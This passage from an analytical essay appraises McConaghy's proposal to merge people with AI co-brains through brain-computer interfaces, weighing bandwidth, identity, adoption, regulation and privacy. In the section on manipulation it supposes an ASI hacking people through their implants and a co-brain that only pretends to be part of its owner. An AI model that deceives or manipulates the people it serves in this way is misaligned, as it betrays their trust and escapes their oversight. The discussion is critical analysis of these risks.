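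This is a strong argument against implants as a way to make people cleverer. McConaghy can answer that the co-brain does much of the thinking itself and the person's brain steers it. Steering depends more on the narrow channel out of the brain than on the wide channel into it. But then he has to show that a person would steer better through an implant than by looking at a screen and saying what they want.

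### How fast is bandwidth growing?

McConaghy expects bandwidth to rise sharply because of what he calls the silicon Midas touch, the idea that any technology that uses silicon improves exponentially. Neural recording is a fair test of this, since modern electrode probes are made of silicon. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio (2026) judges in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that this has largely come true. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which collects newer results, gives a doubling time of about seven years.

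McConaghy is right that the number of recorded neurons grows exponentially, but it doubles only every seven years, so it rises by about half in four years. He estimates that AI capacity grows tenfold a year, which would take a co-brain from a tenth of a brain to a thousand brains over the same period.

Some estimates are faster. *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a blog post, uses a model in which progress itself speeds up to estimate a current doubling time of 3.6 years for electrodes and a little under two for imaging. Stevenson redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. If bandwidth grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the ten-thousandfold increase in the table would take 93 years at one doubling every seven years, 48 years at the blog post's rate for electrodes and about 26 at its rate for imaging.

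Optical imaging has also reached far more cells. It is approaching a million neurons, while electrodes reach about a thousand almost routinely, according to the review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*. But the optical recordings come from animals genetically engineered so that their neurons glow when active. Electrodes also track the timing of signals more closely, according to Stringer and Pachitariu's *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*.

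The number of neurons recorded is only a rough measure of bandwidth. Better software might get more out of each neuron, and more money might make the number grow faster, which is the aim of bci/acc. But Stevenson and Kording found that each doubling of the number of neurons recorded added about the same amount of accuracy to their predictions of any one neuron's activity, so a thousandfold increase would add only about ten times as much as a single doubling.

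### Racing against AI that has no owner

McConaghy's safety rule is that the co-brain's power should rise only as bandwidth does. If bandwidth grows slowly, an owner who follows the rule will fall behind, and the co-brain could lose to an AI that doesn't have to keep pace with a brain. Rutt raised this problem with McConaghy, comparing it to taming a skateboard while doing nothing about a Lamborghini.

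McConaghy accepted the risk but replied that humans start with nearly all the resources, and that a new AI of roughly human ability would probably not get many of them at once. People with co-brains could use this head start, and the more of them there were, the better their chances. He called the outcome an open question. The advantage lasts only while the people who control money and chips decline to give them to the faster AI, and McConaghy himself argues that market forces push these people to hand them over.

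Rutt offered chess as a hopeful precedent. Speaking from memory, he said that for about 18 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human expert with a computer could reliably beat the best computer playing alone. He warned that at today's pace the equivalent period might last only 1.8 years.

McConaghy had seen something similar in chip design. Engineers kept rejecting the circuits that his first company's software produced, for reasons the simulator didn't account for. The company did better once it built tools that let engineers guide the search with real-world knowledge the software lacked.

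These are good examples of people adding something to a more powerful computer, but the chess players and the engineers used ordinary screens and keyboards. The chess partnership ended because computers became so good that human advice stopped helping, and a faster link would not have changed that.

A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thought human-AI hybrids would match AGI for a few weeks or months at most. AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, until the hybrid was effectively an AI system. On this view, any benefit from enhancement has to come earlier, from better decisions about how to build and align the first AGI.

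That suggests using BCIs to enhance a few researchers instead of millions of consumers, an approach some AI safety writers favoured in 2026. A researcher much more capable than anyone today might find a way to align superintelligence, or persuade governments to pause its development. The researcher would only need to think of something useful before ASI arrived, not outperform it. The device would be an artificial neural network that exchanged signals with the brain in the brain's own code, like an extra piece of cortex. It might start by enlarging working memory.

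This requires much less of the technology than bci/acc does, since it needs neither mass adoption nor a thousandfold increase in power. It still needs a network that can learn from a living brain's error signals, and it is unclear where in the brain those signals are or whether an implant could read them. Sending useful signals back is even harder. The commenter also doubted that adult brains have much room for improvement, because much of the variation in ability depends on early development. Everyone else would also have to trust the few people who had been enhanced, which is the kind of concentration McConaghy wants to avoid.

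### Manipulation through the link

Rutt's other worry was that an ASI might hack humans through BCIs. An AI that can stimulate people's neurons directly might make them do anything, without having to persuade them with words and images. Rutt also imagined co-brains arranging lunch reservations and doctors' appointments with one another, and a hostile intelligence emerging from those exchanges with direct access to every owner's brain.

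McConaghy answered that the co-brain would exchange far more information with its owner than with the outside world, which should keep it on the owner's side. He added that the idea of a co-brain hacking its owner makes no sense if it really is part of the owner. But he conceded that a co-brain might only pretend to be part of its owner, and that the biological brain might believe it.

The first half of this answer relies on bandwidth as protection, but a high-bandwidth channel carries manipulation as easily as correction. The second half depends on the co-brain having already become the owner, and the owner would need to find out whether it has. An implant that only reads the brain and replies through a screen would avoid the worst of Rutt's scenario, but it couldn't send signals to the brain, as McConaghy wants later devices to do.

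Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, starts from the opposite assumption and reaches a gloomier conclusion. The study is a mathematical model, with no experiment or data, that compares three ways of enlarging a mind: a brain-machine interface, a brain organoid (brain tissue grown from stem cells) and both together. Kitamura assumes that the user's own brain must do any processing that decides whether consent is valid. An interface can add unlimited computing power, but the brain can exchange only so much information with the machine, which limits the capacity for valid consent. In the model, AI improves exponentially and eventually passes that limit, after which only people with added brain tissue can compete.

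The result follows almost directly from the assumption. McConaghy would say the silicon is part of the user, so its processing counts. Kitamura counts the organoid's processing as the user's but not the chip's, without explaining why living tissue should make that difference. It is also unclear that consent must grow with the machine's power. Patients consent to operations they could never perform, and they don't need to understand twice as much when the surgeon gets better tools.

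### Would the surviving silicon be the same person?

McConaghy's reply to Rutt and his plan for the deathbed both depend on the co-brain being the same person as its owner. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) makes the best case that a person could move into silicon. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does exactly what the old part did. After 100 months the whole brain is silicon. Dave behaves as he always has, and no single month seems to be the one in which he died. Chalmers is reasonably confident that Dave survives.

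McConaghy's co-brain, by contrast, is an addition to the brain, and nothing in his schedule makes it copy what the neurons do. When the brain dies, any memories or traits that exist only in the brain are lost. A larger co-brain would not prevent this, because a machine can have a thousand times the computing power of a brain without containing the person.

Chalmers also describes a case closer to McConaghy's, in which a computer copy of Dave exists while the original Dave is still alive. Most people would say the living man is Dave and the computer is not, which makes it hard to see why the computer should become Dave when the man dies. The same problem arises for a co-brain that its owner could unplug at 60 and leave running in the next room.

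McConaghy's best answer is that decades of shared life might spread one mind across the brain and the co-brain, so that losing the brain would be more like losing a small part of that mind. Chalmers allows that a person could survive even a complete overhaul of the mind if it happened one component at a time, with enough psychological continuity at every stage. For that to apply, the owner's memories, habits and judgement would have to move gradually into the silicon. McConaghy hopes they will, but he has not described a process that would move them.

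Other philosophers would reject even Chalmers's gradual replacement. On biological theories of identity, a person survives only if the brain or the living body does. Susan Schneider, in her book *Artificial You* (2019), warns that people who try to merge with AI may end their own lives in the process. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38% leaned towards saying that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, and 31% leaned towards saying that the person would die.

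Asking the co-brain would not settle the question, since McConaghy expects the silicon side to insist that it is the owner whether or not it is. If the pessimists are right, the 90-year-old who discards the biological brain would die, though McConaghy could still get his more modest wish that some future minds have a human history.

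## How brain interfaces would reach millions of people

McConaghy's plan needs at least millions of people, and ideally billions, to have an interface. He told The Jim Rutt Show that for this to happen, engineers have to build a high-bandwidth device, regulators have to approve it, and the public has to want it.

Neuralink is tackling them in that order, which McConaghy calls the implants-first route. It built an implant, got permission to test it on patients, and has left healthy customers for later. On the masses-first route, a company starts by selling the public a headset or glasses that pick up weaker signals from outside the skull. These devices are easier to engineer and raise fewer regulatory concerns. If the product becomes popular, its owners get used to brain interfaces and start to want faster ones. Once wearables can't get any faster, the next step is an implant or optogenetics,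 which uses light to control nerve cells that carry an added light-sensitive gene.

McConaghy likes the second route because it turns the huge problem of surviving ASI into the ordinary startup problem of making something people want. In his slides, he expects demand for performance to drive the remaining progress, because customers will compare each device with their last one and themselves with patients whose medical implants work better than any headset.

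The consumer neurotechnology business moves faster than the medical one. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, counted 153 consumer companies and 118 medical ones. According to slides by Bernaez (2026) that draw on the think tank's research, consumer firms are more likely to have a product on sale, and they earn comparable revenue with a quarter of the funding. The Centre's *How neurotech companies navigate the grey zone* explains that consumer firms can also avoid medical certification if their products are low-risk and they make no clinical claims.

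The move from headsets to surgical implants is less plausible. A popular headset could reduce demand for implants if it is good enough. Its safety record would also give regulators no evidence about bleeding, infection or how long electrodes last in the brain.

### What people would use them for

McConaghy's first suggestion is silent messaging. The user would write a text by looking at letters, by thinking, or by sub-vocalising, which means forming words too faintly to hear while sensors on the throat pick them up. The reply would appear as subtitles on glasses. The user could also ask a language model questions this way, such as what is next on their to-do list or whether the person across the table is lying.

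Glasses could also record everything their wearer sees and hears. The wearer would search the recording with their eyes or a brain signal, replay a scene and send it to a friend. The most ambitious idea is for people to converse in pictures. One person thinks of an image, sensors on the head pick up a rough version, and an AI turns it into a picture that the person corrects and sends. The friend answers with another picture. McConaghy imagines each picture taking between half a second and three seconds. He hopes people who talk this way will develop a new visual language, much as skilled telegraph operators came to hear Morse code as speech.

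Only the conversation in pictures depends on a brain interface. A camera is enough for the remembering, and eye tracking for the messages and searches. These products could sell in the millions without brain sensors.

Rutt was not persuaded. He had bought Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses, but never found a use for it and eventually gave it away. He said that a new device has to be about five times better than the old one before people will switch, and that he could not imagine wearing a big thing on his face to send slow text messages when he had a phone.

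McConaghy agreed with the test but said he didn't know which product would pass it. He suggested that entrepreneurs list 10 or 50 ideas, rate them by benefit and likely first customers, and try the best. He thought that if many companies did this, some of their products would catch on. Silence alone might be enough of an advantage in some situations, and sending pictures might be a bigger one, since words convey images slowly and lose detail.

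McConaghy is probably right to look beyond typing speed. A 2019 study of 37,000 volunteers by Palin and colleagues found that people type about 36 words a minute on a phone. Five times that speed would be 180 words a minute, faster than most people talk.

### What the sensors can read

McConaghy told Rutt that typing by thought was already possible, incorrectly claiming that Stephen Hawking had typed all his books by EEG, which records faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Hawking selected letters and words on a screen with a hand-held switch and later, as his hand weakened, with a sensor on his glasses that detected his cheek movements.

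In 2015 Chen and colleagues reported that people could type with EEG at up to 60 characters a minute, or about 12 words, by staring at flickering letters. But the EEG was mainly detecting where they were looking, which a camera can do. Decoding what someone types on a keyboard from their brain activity is much harder. Lévy and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) with volunteers who typed memorised sentences. They got 67% of the characters wrong with EEG and 32% with magnetic sensors, which need a large machine in a shielded room.

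McConaghy had higher hopes for near-infrared light, which can detect changes in blood flow near the surface of the brain. He said it could pick up a two-dimensional image from the visual cortex at the back of the head. Rutt suspected that it would reach only the first stage of visual processing and so would not be much use. The method is also poorly suited to exchanging pictures every half-second, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond fully when neurons fire.

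McConaghy reasonably calls eye tracking a poor man's BCI because it feels like control by thought, although it doesn't measure brain activity. He suggests using the eyes to point and EEG to click, which would require only one simple signal from the brain. The closest product to silent messaging already on sale is a wristband that detects muscle signals. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Meta's researchers reported that people wearing this kind of wristband could write 20.9 words a minute by making handwriting movements without a pen.

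Implants do far better. In 2023, one system turned attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute but got 23.8% of the words wrong, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's website. Accuracy has improved since then. In a 2025 study by Card and colleagues, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, used a speech implant at home at about 56 words a minute. In tests, it got up to 99% of his words right.

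That is a great improvement for someone who can't speak, since most people with severe speech or movement disorders use tools that produce only 10–15 words a minute. A healthy person would gain nothing, because talking is faster. These implants read the motor cortex, where the brain prepares the movements of speech, so they pick up what a person is trying to say. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) calls the belief that BCIs read minds a widespread misconception, and notes a significant gap between what neurotechnology companies advertise and what their products do.

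### How many people have implants

In November 2026, about 120 people in China had implants that had been in place for more than a month, the scientist Hong Bo said in 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had more than 30 participants that month. Its competitor Synchron had 10 a year earlier, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). These figures add up to roughly 160 people, not counting participants in academic trials and at other companies.

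Most of these people are in trials. China approved NEO, the first implantable BCI for sale, in March 2026 after a trial with 32 patients, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). Surgeons take 90 minutes to place its eight sensors on the membrane that covers the brain, according to The Next Web (2026). The signals drive an air-powered glove that lets people with spinal injuries grip things. By November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved Neuralink's implant for sale, but it has cleared the company to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS, the kind of trial that companies use to support an application for approval.

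In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. He can use it to move a cursor by thought, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. By October 2026 Neuralink's users could move a cursor faster than healthy people, according to Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). McConaghy expects results like this to make healthy people envious. But moving a cursor is one narrow skill, and few people who can use a mouse would have brain surgery just to point faster.

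No company is known to have put a brain implant in a healthy customer for enhancement. The closest case is that of Phil Kennedy, a neurologist who had electrodes put into his own brain in Belize in 2014, as Daniel Engber reported in Wired. Kennedy could speak normally and wanted research data on speech. The operation left him temporarily unable to talk, and surgeons later had to take out part of the implant because the wound would not heal.

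McConaghy's original window for ASI ends in 2034. For the number of people with implants to grow from 160 to a million by the end of that year, it would have to double about every eight months. Neuralink went from 21 participants in January 2026 to just over 30 in November, a rate that would double the number about every 19 months. At that rate, the 160 people would become about 5,000 by the end of 2034.

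Trial enrolment is a poor measure of demand, because companies and regulators limit how many people can join. Surgical capacity may not be the main limit on adoption. Fewer than 100 operating theatres could perform a million 90-minute procedures in eight years if each ran 2,000 hours a year. But even a useful, approved device can take a long time to spread. Cochlear implants, which give deaf people some hearing, reached a total of one million in about 2022, nearly four decades after US regulators first approved one.

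Wearables could reach millions much sooner. The Neurorights Foundation's *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024) found at least 30 consumer products on sale by April 2024. Companies now sell headbands to help office workers focus, and employers in aviation and mining are testing BCIs that monitor fatigue, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026). The article also summarises a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, which found that no BCI on sale had been shown to take people reliably beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions. Mass adoption of some brain sensor by 2034 is therefore plausible, but the high-bandwidth kind that bci/acc needs looks very unlikely to spread that widely by then unless progress suddenly speeds up.

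### Ways around electrodes

In his slides, McConaghy presents optogenetics as a way to both read from and write to the brain, and calls it "semi-invasive". Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for the science behind it. Hegemann and Nagel identified a protein in algae that opens a channel in the cell membrane when light hits it. In 2005, Deisseroth's team put the protein's gene into rat neurons and made them fire with millisecond pulses of blue light.

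Deisseroth said that light could in principle do the job that electricity does now in BCIs, but that the application "probably will take a little time to build", according to Inside BCI (2026). Neurons in the brain do not respond to light on their own, so each user would need gene therapy as well as a light source. Reading neural activity with light would require a further modification to make active neurons glow. These requirements make the approach more invasive than the term "semi-invasive" suggests.

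The technique is much closer to being used in the eye than in the brain, since light reaches the eye without any hardware. Nanoscope Therapeutics expects an FDA decision in the first half of 2027 on its one-time gene therapy injection for people with severe vision loss from an inherited disease of the retina. In a small trial, the injection improved patients' sight more than a sham injection did. Approval would help show that the gene therapy is safe in the eye, but it would provide little evidence about its safety in the brain.

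The startup Subsense wants to avoid surgery by having people inhale nanoparticles, which a cap with magnetic coils would control inside the brain. The company is still experimenting on mice, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

### Are regulators worrying about the wrong thing?

McConaghy thinks BCI regulation has a "bike-shedding problem". The phrase comes from C. Northcote Parkinson's story of a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed. On McConaghy's slide, regulators give 95% of their attention to whether a device is safe for one specific ailment and 5% to the risk of human extinction.

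He gives no source for those numbers, and the comparison doesn't quite fit, because Parkinson's committee was responsible for both decisions, while the FDA's job is to judge whether a device is safe and effective for the people who get it. Doing that job less carefully would not make AI any safer.

His argument would be stronger if it said that regulators should count benefits to people other than the patient, as medicine already does when surgeons remove a kidney from a healthy donor. But a kidney transplant has a known benefit for the recipient, while nobody has shown that an implant in a healthy person would reduce the danger from ASI. The implant might also give a hostile ASI access to that person's brain.

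The risks to the person are also unclear. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that no type of implant can be treated as generally safe. Studies report neurological and wound complications, and when a device fails, some people lose abilities they have come to depend on. The groups studied are small, sometimes overlap, and have not been followed for long enough. If 1% of implants caused serious harm, implanting a million healthy people would seriously injure 10,000 of them. Besides the harm itself, this would probably end public acceptance.

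McConaghy predicts that if Western governments refuse to allow enhancement, "hungry smaller nations will do it first". So far China is moving fastest, and it has approved an implant only for patients. *Brain implant rivalry* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a US national security analysis warned in 2026 that China was overtaking American development. Rivalry could lead large countries to loosen their rules before any small one does.

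Kennedy's trip to Belize suggests the forecast could still come true. But people who fly abroad for an implant will need someone to repair it, update its software and perhaps remove it after they return home. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), written with people who have taken part in implant trials, urges researchers to help volunteers check a trial's surgical support, financial protections and plans for care afterwards. Customers at an overseas clinic would need at least as much help.

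Wearables also face some regulation. According to Nexithon Technologies, the EU treats every device that stimulates the brain through the skull as a medical device, even if the maker claims no health benefit. A European startup could therefore sell a headset fairly freely only if it reads brain activity without stimulating the brain.

### Who controls the data?

McConaghy told Rutt that privacy is almost certainly the biggest barrier to mass adoption of implants. Nobody can spy on his thoughts now, but a BCI records brain signals and passes them through layers of hardware and software, any of which could leak. He worries about governments that spy through technology companies, and about criminals and jealous partners. Such spying would violate cognitive liberty, the freedom to think without others monitoring or manipulating your thoughts.

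McConaghy proposes that users hold the encryption keys to their own brain data, a principle he calls "Not your keys, not your thoughts". An encryption key is a secret number that turns scrambled data back into something readable. If only the user has it, a company can store brain recordings without being able to read them, and neither can a hacker or a government that seizes its servers. This would be an improvement on trusting the company.

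But software has to unscramble the signals to decode them, and a compromised device could copy them at that moment. Encryption also can't protect a message after the user has sent it, or stop an employer or a court from demanding the key. Nor can it prevent a device from sending harmful signals into the brain with the user's permission.

Brain data also differs from bitcoin because it needs secrecy as well as control. A bitcoin key controls who can spend a coin, but anyone can read the record of transactions. McConaghy's slides end with minds that run entirely on blockchains, where thousands of computers keep copies of the data that nobody can delete. If someone stole the key or broke the encryption, the owner could not take the data back.

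*Superintelligence, Superintimate* adds a useful suggestion to decode signals on the implant or a nearby device and send out only the resulting commands. It also proposes limiting commercial BCIs to the brain's movement areas unless the user gives informed consent to more. That rule would complicate McConaghy's plan, because conversation in pictures needs access to the visual cortex, and a co-brain that learns from unspoken approval or unease would need access to even more private activity.

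The law is only beginning to deal with any of this.

| Law | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2021 | Protects brain activity and information from it in the constitution | Leaves the details to other laws |
| Colorado, 2024 | Requires companies to get consent before processing neural data | Covers only data meant for identifying people |
| California, 2024 | Lets consumers limit how companies use their neural data | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural data |
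| California, from January 2027 | Stops employers using AI workplace tools to collect workers' neural data | Exempts safety uses and some defence and aerospace work |

California's consumer law probably wouldn't cover a guess about someone's mood based on their eye movements, so the devices McConaghy expects people to buy first could fall outside it. The employer rule deals with pressure that encryption can't prevent, because a worker who holds the only key to a headband's data may still feel unable to refuse when the boss asks for it.

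### Who could afford one?

McConaghy says the plan needs "a good chunk of humanity" to become competitive with AI. He mainly hopes the market will provide wide access, as many companies compete and each generation of devices improves on the last. Smartphones spread this way, but implanted brain interfaces also require surgery.

Even patients may struggle to pay. One Shanghai insurance scheme covers NEO, but reimburses at most 30% of the cost. In the United States, it is uncertain what Medicare and private insurers will cover, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO. Insurers have even less reason to pay for enhancing healthy people.

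If implants make people think faster and earn more, as McConaghy expects, the first buyers will be better able to afford the next model. Others may feel they have to get implants to keep their jobs. According to Nexithon Technologies' summary, the RAND Europe report recommends that governments protect the right to refuse enhancement and act early on unequal access. It notes that anti-discrimination law does not yet distinguish between people with and without enhancements.

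McConaghy said that anyone who wants to stay biological can. But by his own ant analogy, people without a co-brain would have no guarantee that either enhanced humans or ASI would respect their interests. If the plan reached only the rich, it might keep some humans competitive but leave everyone else with both enhanced humans and ASI to worry about.
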